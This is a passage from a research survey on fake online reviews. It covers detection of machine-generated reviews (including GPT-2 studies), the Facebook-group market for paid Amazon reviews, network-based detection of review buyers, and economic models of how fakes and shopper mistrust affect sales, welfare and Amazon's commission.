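Yao and colleagues could still detect the network's reviews by machine. A classifier trained on Yelp's filtered reviews, using 77 features of language, did badly, with a precision of 18% and a recall of 58% at the network's hardest setting. They then built a detector that compared patterns of characters. Its F-score was 98% after training on 120,000 of the network's own reviews and 80% after training on only 1,000.

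They expected the computation needed to train better networks to protect platforms. Doubling a network from 1,024 to 2,048 units, the largest size they tested, reduced detection by only 2.7% but made training take more than five times as long. They assumed each attacker would have to train a network from scratch. In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2, a language model it had already trained on text from millions of web pages. Adelani, Mai and colleagues adapted the smallest version to Yelp reviews in five days and to Amazon reviews in two weeks (*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, 2019).

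The 80 volunteers found the generated reviews as fluent as human ones. When asked to pick the real review from a set of four, they chose more or less at random. Three existing detectors also performed poorly, including one with a reported accuracy of 92% on machine-written text.

### What a score of 97% measures

Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Stay On-Topic* that a detector can succeed against one generator and fail against another. They adapted a translation program to turn a restaurant's name, location, type of food and star rating into a review. Classifiers trained on earlier kinds of fake reviews, including those from Yao's network, failed to detect the results. The researchers then trained a detector on their own program's reviews and reached an F-score of 97%.

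People were also bad at spotting fakes. In a test with one fake for every six genuine reviews, native English speakers had an average F-score of 47%, compared with 42% for guessing. Vice quoted Juuti as saying that readers mistook up to 60% of the fakes for real reviews. On average, more experienced readers missed 3.2 of every four fakes by the new program, but only 1.5 of every four by a copy of Yao's.

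A detector can reach 97% by learning patterns specific to one program. In an early version of Juuti's program, 43% of sentences began with "Great food". If each sentence had that chance independently, 94% of five-sentence reviews would contain at least one such opening, so a detector could do very well by looking for that phrase. The researchers removed the pattern by making the program less likely to choose common openings and repeat words, after which the phrase would no longer help a detector find the fake reviews.

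The same caution applies to Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues' *Creating and Detecting Fake Reviews of Online Products* (2022), in which GPT-2 wrote the fakes. People distinguished them from genuine reviews with about 55% accuracy, while a classifier trained on GPT-2's reviews reached about 97%. That advantage was measured on text from a known generator, but a platform rarely knows which generator a faker uses, and it also has to catch fakes that people write.

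By 2026 the programs in the table were far behind publicly available language models, so neither the human nor the machine scores reflect how well detection works today. The studies also used different measures, so their rows are only roughly comparable.

| Year | Study | Source of the fakes | Human accuracy | Machine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Ott and colleagues | Paid crowd workers | 53–62% | 90% |
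| 2013 | Mukherjee and colleagues | Reviews that Yelp filtered | Not measured | 68% from wording; 83% from behaviour; up to 86% from both |
| 2013 | Mukherjee and colleagues | Crowd workers in training, Yelp in testing | Not measured | 53–55% |
| 2017 | Yao and colleagues | Recurrent neural network | Caught 16% of fakes at worst | F-score of 98% on its own generator |
| 2018 | Juuti and colleagues | Adapted translation program | F-score of 47%, against 42% for guessing | F-score of 97% on its own generator |
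| 2019 | Adelani and colleagues | GPT-2 | About chance | Three existing detectors struggled |
| 2022 | Salminen and colleagues | GPT-2 | 55% | 97% on its own generator |

### The British government's estimate

The British government commissioned Alma Economics, a consultancy, to study how common fake reviews were on shopping sites. The resulting study, *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), trained a classifier on the products that Hollenbeck's group had seen sellers promote on Facebook, and on competing products. It then applied the classifier to 2.1 million reviews on nine sites popular in Britain, and estimated that 11 to 15% were fake.

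The lower end of that range comes from Amazon, with estimates of 11.1% for home and kitchen goods, 11.5% for sports and outdoor goods and 12.9% for electronics. The upper end includes estimates of 33% to 46% for eight other sites, which Alma Economics advised treating with much more caution because it had far fewer reviews from them. The Amazon reviews end in October 2018, so even these estimates describe the market before GPT-2.

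The classifier was right about more than 99.9% of the reviews held out of its training, but this figure may greatly overstate its ability. Alma Economics trained it on 80% of the reviews and tested it on the other 20%. The classifier's features describe products, such as the average rating or the number of reviewers shared with other products. If reviews of the same kettle fell into both groups, it could recognise the kettle and repeat the label it had learned. Ott's group had avoided this problem by holding out whole hotels. The Facebook data also often do not show which of a product's reviews were fake, so if the classifier labelled all of them fake, its estimate of fake reviews would include many honest ones.

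Alma Economics found that adding features of the wording did not improve its classifier, which already scored above 99.9% and so had almost no room to improve, whatever the wording contained. It took the result as evidence that fakes had grown more like genuine reviews over time. That is plausible, because filters remove the crudest fakes and sellers learn from the ones that survive, but the study did not compare the wording of fakes from different years.

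An experiment in the same study gives better evidence on why the quality of the writing matters. About 4,800 British adults chose one of three similar products on an imitation shopping site, all rated 4.5 stars and priced about the same. For some participants, five of one product's 25 reviews were fakes the researchers had written. Clumsy fakes made people 5.3% less likely to choose the product, while well-written ones made them 3.1% more likely to choose it, and 9.2% more likely if it cost over £80. The participants were not spending their own money, so they may have read less carefully than real shoppers. Some also saw a notice that the site had taken steps against misleading content, but it had no measurable effect on their choices.

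## 2018 to 2022: watching sellers buy reviews and Amazon delete them

Wording alone did not reveal which reviews were fake, so some researchers observed sellers buying them. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, then tracked the sellers' products on Amazon. They could see what happened to a product before, during and after its seller bought reviews, and how long Amazon took to respond.

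### A refund for five stars

In the usual deal, a customer buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds her outside Amazon. For about 15% of the products, the seller also offered a cash payment, which averaged $6.24. The seller recovers most of the refund from the sale, so a fake review costs him roughly what the product cost to make, plus taxes and fees.

The seller pays only after the review is posted, so he runs little risk of paying for a bad one. Because the purchase is real, the review counts as verified, and a comparison like the one between Expedia and TripAdvisor would not detect these fakes.

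The deal also helps explain why the researchers saw sellers buying only favourable reviews. To attack a competitor, a seller would have to pay the full price of the competitor's product and recover none of it, and the competitor's lost sales would be spread over many other sellers. On TripAdvisor, a bad review required no purchase, and a hotel next door could expect to win many of the lost guests.

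Many sellers use agents to recruit reviewers. In *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak and Shafiq (2021) surveyed 38 agents and 36 reviewers found through Facebook groups. The agents lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh, and all said their sellers were in China. They earned $4 or $5 per review, while their other income averaged about $100 a month. They worked in teams of 10 to 200 people under an administrator who dealt with several sellers, and the agents who got the most reviews received bonuses.

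The reviewers lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Their incomes ranged from $25,000 to $230,000 a year. One got a desk, a humidifier, vacuum cleaners and other items for a new home, while others resold what they received. Most knew they were breaking Amazon's rules. Three-quarters had learned of the trade through targeted Facebook ads.

People who agree to answer a survey about fraud may not be typical. But unlike the Mechanical Turk workers in the hotel experiment, these reviewers were ordinary Amazon customers who had the product, and many of their other purchases and reviews were genuine.

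### Which products bought reviews

The assistants were undergraduates at UCLA, according to RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews*. From October 2019 to June 2020 they picked posts more or less at random, found the products on Amazon, and noted when each seller started and stopped recruiting. They identified about 1,500 products. The market was easy to find, and on an average day in 2020 the researchers counted about 23 active groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new review requests, though many people belonged to more than one group. When Facebook deleted groups, others soon appeared.

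A comparison with products in the same search results shows that most products whose sellers bought reviews were neither new products without reviews nor bad products with low ratings.

| | Products whose sellers sought fakes | Competing products |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median age | 5 months | 15 months |
| Average rating | 4.4 stars | 4.2 stars |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

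Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon, and about 8% had no reviews. The products came from many categories, and the most common type, humidifiers, made up only about 1%. Almost none belonged to a well-known brand. This fits the evidence from restaurants that chains have less to gain from reviews, but such brands could also be buying reviews through more private channels.

The high average rating of 4.4 stars does not show that the products were good, because it may already have included fake reviews from earlier campaigns that the assistants did not see.

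### What the reviews did for sales

Around the time a seller started recruiting reviewers, the average rating of the product's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The increase in ratings faded within two to four weeks. The product also ranked higher in Amazon's search results, and most of that gain remained two months after the seller stopped recruiting.

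Sellers tended to cut prices and buy more advertising when they bought fake reviews, so the reviews may not have caused the whole increase in sales. To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around then, and those products gained few or no reviews. The researchers compared them with products whose sellers had started at other times.

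Amazon ranks products by sales, and the best seller is number 1. After recruiting began, the unlucky products' rank numbers rose by about 22%, probably because their sales had already been falling. The other products' rank numbers fell by about 16%. Relative to where they started, the unlucky products ended up with rank numbers about 45% higher than the others.

The unlucky products were older and already had more reviews, so the researchers used a matched sample to make the two groups more alike. They also repeated the analysis with the purge date moved four weeks earlier or later, and the difference disappeared, as expected if the purge had caused it. This is good evidence that fake reviews raise sales, though a change in rank does not translate directly into a number of units sold.

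### What the one-star reviews suggest about quality

After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales and ratings fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Sherry He and colleagues took this as a sign that the products were worse than buyers had expected.

Part of the rise in the share of one-star reviews could occur simply because the seller stops buying fakes. Suppose a product gets six honest reviews a week, one of them with one star. If the seller adds six fakes a week, the one-star share drops from 17% to 8%. When he stops, it returns to 17%, even though honest customers' opinion of the product hasn't changed.

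The comparison with the period before recruiting is therefore more informative, and ratings ended up lower than they were then. Hollenbeck also told Nautilus that one-star reviews of these products criticise quality or value, while those of other products are often about customer service or a problem specific to one buyer. Some buyers may have given one star to lower an inflated average, but they too must have felt that the product did not deserve its rating.

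These results bear on whether better or worse firms fake more, a question on which the 2006 models differed. When sellers bought reviews for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than 20% of the ratings were one-star two months after the campaign, and that share had risen much more than it had for older products. Fakes are easiest to defend for new products, since a good product with no reviews might need a few to get started. On this evidence, though, the sellers in these groups mostly used fakes to sell poor products. The study compared these new products with older ones that also bought fakes, not with new ones that bought none, so it does not show how much worse they were than ordinary new products.

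### Why slow deletion leaves sellers most of the gain

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, compared with 23% on competing products. It seems to have chosen which reviews to delete fairly well. The deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, against 4.24 for those that remained, and about 98% of them were verified. They were also longer and had more photos, so a filter that judged reviews by how thorough they looked would have kept many of them. During the March purge, the deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers, which suggests that Amazon was looking at accounts as well as text.

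The 43% includes any honest reviews that Amazon deleted and leaves out fakes that Amazon blocked before anyone could see them, so it is not the filter's recall.

Amazon was also slow to delete reviews. Deleted reviews had stayed up for a median of 53 days and an average of more than 100, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By the time Amazon acted, most sellers had finished recruiting and benefited from the higher ratings.

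Suppose that a batch of fakes brings a seller an extra $20 of profit on the first day, and that this amount halves every three weeks as honest reviews accumulate. If Amazon never deleted the batch, it would bring in about $600. If Amazon deletes it after *T* days, the seller keeps this share of the total:

1 − 2^(−*T*/21).

| Amazon deletes the batch after | Seller's gain | Share of the maximum |
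|---|---:|---:|
| 1 day | $20 | 3% |
| 7 days | $120 | 21% |
| 30 days | $380 | 63% |
| 53 days | $500 | 83% |
| 100 days | $580 | 96% |

In this example, a filter that catches every fake after 53 days takes away 17% of the seller's gain, while one that catches only 43% of fakes, but within a week, takes away 34%. Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a filter deters sellers, because a fake removed after three months counts the same as one removed the next morning.

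The example may even overstate how much late deletion hurts a seller. It assumes that the benefit ends when the review disappears, but He and colleagues found that products kept their better search positions after Amazon had deleted many of their reviews. They saw no sign that Amazon lowered these products in its search results or banned their sellers.

Sellers can also replace deleted reviews. Oak and Shafiq obtained lists of about 1,600 products from agents and checked their reviews every week for six weeks. Nearly half of the products lost no reviews, and Amazon removed only 20 products from the site. Six weeks is shorter than the 53-day median, so the audit would have missed many later deletions. They still identified 32 products that lost reviews and then regained them through a new campaign, and another 29 that went through repeated rounds of deletion and replacement.

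### Finding products that share reviewers

Oak and Shafiq also tried to detect the products from public information such as ratings, review length and photos. Their best classifier was right 82% of the time. They compared these products with ones Amazon itself sold, assuming that Amazon would not buy fake reviews, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell Amazon's goods from those of outside sellers.

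He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, looked instead at who had written the reviews. They built a network of products, linking any two that had a reviewer in common. Ordinary products draw their reviews from millions of customers, so they seldom share many reviewers. Sellers who buy reviews have to recruit from a much smaller group, so their products often share reviewers.

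If two products each have *n* reviews from people chosen at random out of a pool of *N*, the expected number of reviewers they share is

*n*² / *N*.

If reviewers chose products at random, two products with 50 reviews each from a Facebook group of 16,000 people would share an average of about 0.16 reviewers. For two products that draw on the 6.1 million people who reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen goods, the average would be about 0.0004, nearly 400 times smaller. Ordinary products share more reviewers than this because real customers do not choose at random, and people who buy a tent may also buy a camping stove, but the difference is still large enough to be useful.

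The most informative measure was the clustering coefficient. For a humidifier, this is calculated from the products that share a reviewer with it, and it equals the fraction of pairs of those products that also share a reviewer. If there are four such products, they form six pairs, and if five of those pairs share a reviewer, the coefficient is 5/6. A high value suggests that all of these products draw on the same group of reviewers.

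The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the products in their sample and tested them on the rest. The AUC in the table is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen product whose seller bought fake reviews higher than a randomly chosen product whose seller did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 0.89 |
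| Ratings, timing and other data about the reviews | 81% | 0.87 |
| Wording | 77% | 0.86 |
| Images | 60% | 0.59 |
| All of these | 86% | 0.93 |

In the published paper, the model has an accuracy of 86% and an AUC of 0.93. UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* reported that the model "identified fake reviews with 93% accuracy", and others have repeated the number. The model identifies products whose sellers bought reviews, but not which of those products' reviews are fake. It correctly flagged 83% of these products and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. If one product in ten had bought reviews, only about 44% of the flagged products would have them, which is enough to choose products for closer inspection but not to punish their sellers automatically.

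He and colleagues then grouped about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters, without telling the program which products had bought reviews. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because nobody knew which of these products had really bought fakes. The researchers' own classifier had identified the suspects, and it relied heavily on the same network measures as the clustering, so the two methods were bound to agree to some extent.

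### Why links are harder to hide than words

Shared reviewers were only slightly more informative than ratings and timing. The stronger reason to use them is that they are harder for sellers to disguise. A reviewer can easily change her wording, but agents would have to recruit twice as many people to halve the expected overlap between products, and millions to make the overlap look ordinary. A seller also can't control, and may not know, which other sellers hire the same reviewers.

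This is a sound economic argument, but the study did not test it. In 2019 and 2020 sellers had little reason to hide these links, because they did not know anyone was looking for them. They could still adapt by buying fewer reviews. A seller who buys half as many for each of two products reduces the expected overlap between them by three-quarters, but also gets a smaller boost. Agents could divide their reviewers into separate circles, or rely more on people who write few paid reviews and many honest ones. These changes would make fake reviews more expensive or less effective, which helps a platform even if it never catches the sellers.

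Most of the adaptation researchers had seen by 2022 was simpler. As filters got better at recognising automated accounts and careless text, sellers switched to real purchases by customers with established accounts. When one recruiting channel closed, they used another. Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups in July 2022, and Facebook had already removed one group with over 43,000 members that year.

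### The market in 2026

Four years later, the trade was still easy to find. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who still use Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, and specialised websites that coordinate people or bots. The trade extends well beyond Amazon. Some Canadian professional practices, for example, have reportedly paid for Google reviews. Osborne concludes that brokers have kept up with detection. The organisation campaigns against the power of large companies and argues for heavier obligations on platforms, but its account of the market agrees with earlier research.

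Recruiters have also moved to other services. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition regulator alleged in September 2026 that one man had provided fake reviews to about 100 businesses. He allegedly used AI-generated text and paid reviewers through the messaging service Telegram. The businesses had a dashboard for managing their ratings.

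Recruited reviewers still leave traces that outsiders can find. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to identify 92.2% of the reviewers they had independently observed in recruitment. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. When they applied the method to Amazon reviews from a 2023 collection, about one in eight verified five-star reviews fit a pattern that suggested coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be honest, since a product can attract genuine customers during a campaign. Fakes from channels that leave a different pattern would also be missing from the count.

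Better detection alone would still let sellers keep what they gain before Amazon acts. Osborne and the 2022 network study both recommend lowering the search position of products whose sellers buy reviews, which would remove an advantage that remains after Amazon deletes the reviews. Osborne and his colleagues preferred this to banning sellers, because bans would harm anyone the model had wrongly flagged and because a seller could buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned.

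## 2022 to 2025: what removing fakes is worth to the platform

Amazon was slow to delete the fake reviews that researchers had watched sellers buy. Whether faster removal would increase Amazon's profits depends on how fake reviews change what people buy, what sellers charge and how much shoppers trust ratings. Economists began estimating these effects in 2022.

### What misled shoppers lose

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, asked 10,000 people in the UK to shop on an imitation of Amazon. Each participant chose a type of product (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then picked one of five models, all at the same price. Which?, the study's funder, had classed one model as a "Best Buy", one as a "Don't Buy" and the other three as mediocre, but participants did not see these verdicts. They had a reason to choose carefully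 because they had a chance of receiving the model they picked.

When the reviews were accurate, about 10.5% of participants picked the Don't Buy model. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding glowing fake reviews raised it by about 6 more, to roughly 22%.

Careless fakes, in which reviewers admitted taking payment or described the wrong product, worked about as well. Clumsy fakes had put people off in the British government's experiment, but the products there all had the same rating, so shoppers couldn't use the stars to choose between them. Here the inflated stars alone may have swayed people, since those shown the careless fakes were less likely to say they had read the reviews.

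To value the bad choices, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 adults full and accurate information about the products and asked for the most they would pay for each. The procedure then draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the stated amount. It is best to answer honestly, because someone who overstates may pay too much and someone who understates may miss a bargain. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text together cost participants about $0.12 for every dollar spent. About 12 more people in every hundred had picked the poor model, so if those 12 bore the whole loss, each of them lost value roughly equal to the product's price.

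People who did not trust reviews lost $0.08 per dollar, compared with $0.13 for those who did. Fake reviews had larger effects on people who often shopped online. A warning at the top of the search page, with tips on spotting fakes, cut the loss by 44%.

Everyone in this experiment had to take one of the five models at a fixed price, whereas real shoppers can leave without buying and real sellers change their prices. The experiment therefore captures only part of the misinformation effect, which is the change in purchases and prices caused by ratings that fakes have inflated. Because it also held constant how much people trusted reviews beforehand, it leaves out the mistrust effect, which is the change caused by shoppers' belief that some ratings are fake. That belief also reduces honest sellers' sales, even in markets with no fake reviews.

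### What shoppers believe about fakes

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li estimated both effects on Amazon in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. They started from the roughly 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook. In a December 2024 draft, they modeled how shoppers read ratings, what they then buy and how sellers set prices in response.

In the model, a product's quality is the share of honest reviewers who would give it five stars. A wary shopper allows for the chance that the seller has bought fakes. If *R* is the quality that the rating suggests, *F* the quality she would expect if she knew the seller had bought fakes, and *s* the chance that he did, she expects a quality of

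*sF* + (1 − *s*)*R*.

Suppose a product's rating suggests a quality of 90 if the seller is honest, but only 60 if he bought fake reviews. A shopper who thinks there is a 40% chance he bought them expects a quality of 78. She underestimates the product by 12 points if the seller is honest, and probably still overestimates it if he isn't.

To estimate which reviews were fake, the researchers labelled a reviewer as fake if she had given five stars to several products that their network method had classified as buying reviews. By this rule, an average of 47% of a product's five-star reviews were fake in the Facebook sample, compared with 0.6% for honest products.

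Leaving those reviews out, they estimated an average quality of 41% for products with fakes and 64% for honest ones. Fakes can hide a gap that large, because if 40% of the reviews of a product with a quality of 41% are fake, about 65% of its reviews are positive, close to the figure for the average honest product. The estimate agrees with the one-star reviews that followed the Facebook campaigns and is further evidence that worse sellers did more of the faking. However, the rule labels only five-star reviews as fake, so each honest review it mislabels makes a product with fakes look worse than it is.

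To learn what shoppers believed, the researchers surveyed 401 people in July 2023. Each person looked at ten Amazon product pages and estimated the probability that the seller had bought fake reviews. The average estimate was 42% for sellers who had bought them and 39% for sellers who had not, so people could barely tell the two groups apart from the product pages. A second group of 100 people could also open a sample of the reviews, and usually did. Their average estimates were 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively.

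People were therefore about right that fakes were common, but they could not tell where the fakes were. They grew more suspicious as the rating rose and paid little attention to the number of reviews. Yet UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reported that a high rating is a poor sign of faking and that a large number of reviews is one of the best signs that a rating is credible.

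The survey's payment scheme rewarded extreme answers rather than honest ones. Someone who answered *x*% earned *x* cents if the seller had bought fake reviews and 100 − *x* cents if not. A person who believed the chance was 40% could therefore expect 52 cents from answering 40% but 60 cents from answering zero. The median answers, 40% and 36%, suggest that many people gave their real guess anyway. Participants also gave Amazon's own gift card an average 11% chance of having fake reviews, so some of the measured suspicion may be noise.

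### Four versions of the same market

The next step was to connect beliefs to sales. In the researchers' demand model, the appeal of a product to a shopper is

*βq* − *αp* + *x*,

where *q* is the quality she expects, *p* is the price and *x* covers everything else, including the product's age and its position in the search results. The weights *α* and *β* differ between shoppers. Each shopper buys the product that appeals to her most, or nothing if none appeals enough.

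The researchers fitted this model to weekly data on 3,832 products, grouped into small markets of products that appeared together in searches. On average, sales fell by 1.9% when a product's price rose by 1%, and rose by 1.5% when shoppers' estimate of its quality rose by 1%. The second figure depends on the assumption that changes in a product's rating are largely unrelated to anything else that affects its sales. Sellers tend to advertise more when they buy fake reviews. The model accounts for price and search position, but any other benefit of the advertising would be counted as an effect of the rating.

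They then simulated the market with and without fakes, and with trusting and wary shoppers. Removing the fakes lowered the ratings of products that had them by an average of 0.7 stars. In each simulation, sellers adjusted their prices until no seller could gain by changing only its own price. The simulations ran week by week, because a product that sells less this week gets fewer honest reviews and a lower search position later.

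| | Neither effect | Misinformation only | Mistrust only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fakes in the ratings | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shoppers suspect fakes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Units sold, sellers with fakes | 662,000 | 844,000 | 642,000 | 830,000 |
| Units sold, honest sellers | 4,465,000 | 4,351,000 | 4,396,000 | 4,280,000 |
| Average price, sellers with fakes | $30.77 | $31.52 | $30.67 | $31.43 |
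| Average price, honest sellers | $37.96 | $37.85 | $37.92 | $37.81 |
| Change in shoppers' welfare | 0 | −0.79% | +0.15% | −0.68% |
| Amazon's commission | $18.77m | $18.90m | $18.44m | $18.59m |

Welfare here means the value shoppers get from their purchases, minus what they pay. Nearly all the harm to it comes from misinformation. Shoppers who trust reviews buy 28% more from sellers with fake reviews, and at higher prices. Honest sellers cut their prices to compete, which benefits the people who still buy from them, but these savings don't make up for the bad purchases.

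Mistrust also leads shoppers to make mistakes, but most are small. A shopper who discounts every high rating may pass over the best kettle but will usually buy one nearly as good. With prices fixed, mistrust alone produced about 150,000 mistakes in the sample and cost the average shopper about a cent. When sellers could change their prices, shoppers gained about three cents each, because good sellers found it harder to stand out through their ratings and had to compete on price.

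With both effects present, the average shopper lost about $0.15. The draft's introduction puts the loss at $0.24, but the smaller number fits the simulated totals. Shoppers lost about half a cent per dollar of sales, roughly one-twentieth of the rate in the experiment with the imitation site. Shoppers in the model can decline to buy, and they already discount ratings. Fakes also changed fewer of their choices. The share of sales going to sellers with fakes rose from 13% to 16%, whereas the share of participants choosing the Don't Buy product doubled in the experiment. The experiment better shows what happens to a shopper who meets a well-promoted bad product, while the model gives a better estimate of the average loss across a market.

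### Quiet and visible removal

The model counts Amazon's commission as 10% of sales. In the actual market, sellers post fakes and shoppers suspect them, so Amazon starts from the state with both effects and $18.59 million. Its choices then look like this:

| Amazon's policy | Commission | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave the fakes and the mistrust | $18.59m | 0 |
| Remove the fakes without shoppers noticing | $18.44m | −0.8% |
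| Remove the fakes and fully restore trust | $18.77m | +1.0% |
| Restore trust but leave the fakes | $18.90m | +1.7% |

Quiet removal, in which the platform deletes fakes without shoppers knowing, is the worst of these for Amazon. Products with fakes lose sales, and honest products don't gain all of those sales because shoppers still suspect them. In the model, fakes raise Amazon's commission by 0.7% to 0.8% whether or not shoppers trust the ratings, while mistrust lowers it by 1.6% to 1.7%.

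Removing fake reviews therefore pays only if enough people hear of it and believe it. If commission rises in proportion to trust, Amazon has to win back about 45% of the lost trust to break even on removing every fake. That might be hard, because the survey participants could not tell products with fake reviews from those without, so they might not notice from the product pages alone that the fakes had gone.

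Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li conclude that Amazon would profit most by advertising strict rules and sophisticated enforcement while removing only as many fakes as it must to be believed. This is also the least honest policy, and they doubt that shoppers would keep fully trusting Amazon while the fakes remained, because shoppers learn from disappointing purchases and from the news. A platform that plans only a few quarters ahead may still find the policy tempting.

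The same figures give Amazon a reason to avoid the warning that cut shoppers' losses by 44% in the experiment. The warning helped people by making them warier, and warier shoppers buy less from the platform. The experiment could not measure this drop in sales because participants had to choose one of the five models.

### Does Amazon gain from fakes overall?

The December 2024 draft by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li gives conflicting results on whether fake reviews benefit Amazon. They write in the text that fakes raise total revenue on the platform by 0.35%, so Amazon would lose slightly by eliminating them and the mistrust they cause. But in their table of simulated markets, commission is about 1.0% lower with both fakes and mistrust than with neither. In an appendix, they repeat the simulations with the flow of honest reviews held fixed, and commission is still 0.9% lower.

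The mismatch appeared before the draft, in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, Gandhi and Hollenbeck's (2023) slides for a talk at the US Federal Trade Commission. They concluded that fakes increase the platform's profits, although their table showed its revenue about 0.2% lower with fakes and mistrust than without. The conclusion had changed by August 2025, when the National Bureau of Economic Research published a version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* whose abstract states that fakes "ultimately harm the platform".

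The tables and the later abstract agree, so Amazon probably loses a little from fakes once their effect on trust is included. The 2025 version changed the estimates for sellers only slightly. UCLA Anderson Review gave a 27.2% rise in unit sales for sellers who buy fakes and a 4.4% fall for honest sellers, compared with 25.4% and 4.1% in the draft. It also reported that quiet removal was still the most harmful policy for Amazon's revenue in the short run. This is consistent with Amazon losing from fakes, because deleting them can still lose a platform money if the deletions don't repair the trust that the fakes have damaged.

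All of these differences are small, and costs that the model omits could outweigh them. The model assumes that no shoppers give up on Amazon after a bad purchase, though Nosko and Tadelis found that eBay buyers blame the whole site for one bad seller. If leaving the fakes up would eventually drive away shoppers who account for more than 0.8% of spending, even quiet removal would pay. The model also omits two things that make removal less profitable: the cost of running a filter and the advertising that sellers with fakes buy from Amazon.

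The results also come from one marketplace and, within it, only from markets the researchers chose because a seller there had bought fakes in 2019 or 2020. The percentages would be different for Amazon as a whole, and they would not carry over to Yelp because it earns no commissions.

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li also simulated a harsher policy, in which Amazon deletes the products themselves. Shoppers were worse off, while honest sellers faced less competition, raised their prices by 1.5% and earned about 15% more. Shoppers still lost when Amazon deleted only some of the products, in the order best for shoppers. This is another argument against bans, besides the risk of punishing innocent sellers. However, the researchers did not simulate the demotion in search results that Hollenbeck and others had proposed.

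### What a fake costs the seller

How many fakes a platform has to deal with depends on what they cost sellers and what they bring in. In *Misinformation and Mistrust* the net cost of one fake, after the seller has refunded the reviewer, is

*c* + (*t* + *f* + *tf* + *a*)*p* + *r*,

where *c* is the cost of making the product, *p* its price, *t* the sales tax rate, *f* PayPal's fee, *a* Amazon's commission and *r* any extra cash for the reviewer. With a tax of 6.56%, a fee of 2.9%, a commission of 15% and no extra cash, this comes to roughly *c* + 0.25*p*.

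If a seller buys a fake review for a $30 product that costs $10 to make, the reviewer first pays Amazon $30 plus about $2 in tax, and Amazon passes $25.50 on to the seller. The seller then sends the reviewer $32 through PayPal, which charges the seller about $0.90. Including the product, the seller loses about $17.50. An ordinary sale of the same item earns the seller $15.50, so the seller recovers the loss once the review brings in two more customers.

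Sellers with thin margins need many more extra sales to pay for a fake review. Gandhi and Hollenbeck's slides compare two products that both sell for $25, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. With an 8% commission, the first needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake and the second needs 8.1. At the 15% rate, the same arithmetic gives about 3.4 and 21. Fakes are therefore more profitable for sellers with higher margins. Gandhi and Hollenbeck treat the product that costs less to make as lower in quality, which would mean that sellers of poor goods gain more from fakes, but efficient production can also raise margins.

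According to the simulations, fake reviews were a good investment for the sellers who bought them. A fake cost a median of $11.70, and the median extra profit over the next four weeks was $55.15. Most of these sellers would recover the cost of even their last fake within a few quarters. Only about half of honest sellers, whose products usually had more and better reviews, would recover the cost of a first fake within two years.

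These times assume that the fake stays up. If the $55.15 arrives evenly over the four weeks, a typical fake pays for itself in about six days, while the fakes that Amazon deleted had stayed up for a median of 53 days. Amazon would have to delete a typical fake within the first week for the seller to lose money on it. Slower deletion still matters for a seller who has already bought many fakes, because each additional one raises his rating by less and takes longer to recover its cost.

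The formula leaves out the risk of punishment and any reluctance to cheat. Many honest sellers could apparently have profited from buying fake reviews within two years, so these omitted factors probably matter. Some sellers may also be unwilling to wait two years for a return. New laws have increased the risk of punishment.

Attacking a rival on Amazon requires buying its product at full price and is a much worse investment. The median cost of a bad review for the closest competitor was $26.48, and the review earned the attacker only $5.21 over four weeks, so recovering the cost would take about 20 weeks. The competitor also has a strong incentive to investigate and report the attack.

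### Telling customers who cheated

If removing fake reviews pays only when people know about it, a platform could announce the removals. Yelp has done this since October 2012, when it began posting consumer alerts on the pages of businesses it suspected of buying reviews. The alerts stay up for at least 90 days, or longer if the suspicious activity continues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yelp's new weapon against fake reviews* (2012).

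An alert assures readers that someone is policing the reviews, but it also reminds them that businesses fake reviews, which may make them doubt the rest of the site. In *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, Watson, Matherly and Kirmani tested which effect is stronger. They used experiments and 749,514 Yelp reviews of 4,963 businesses that had received alerts between 2012 and 2023.

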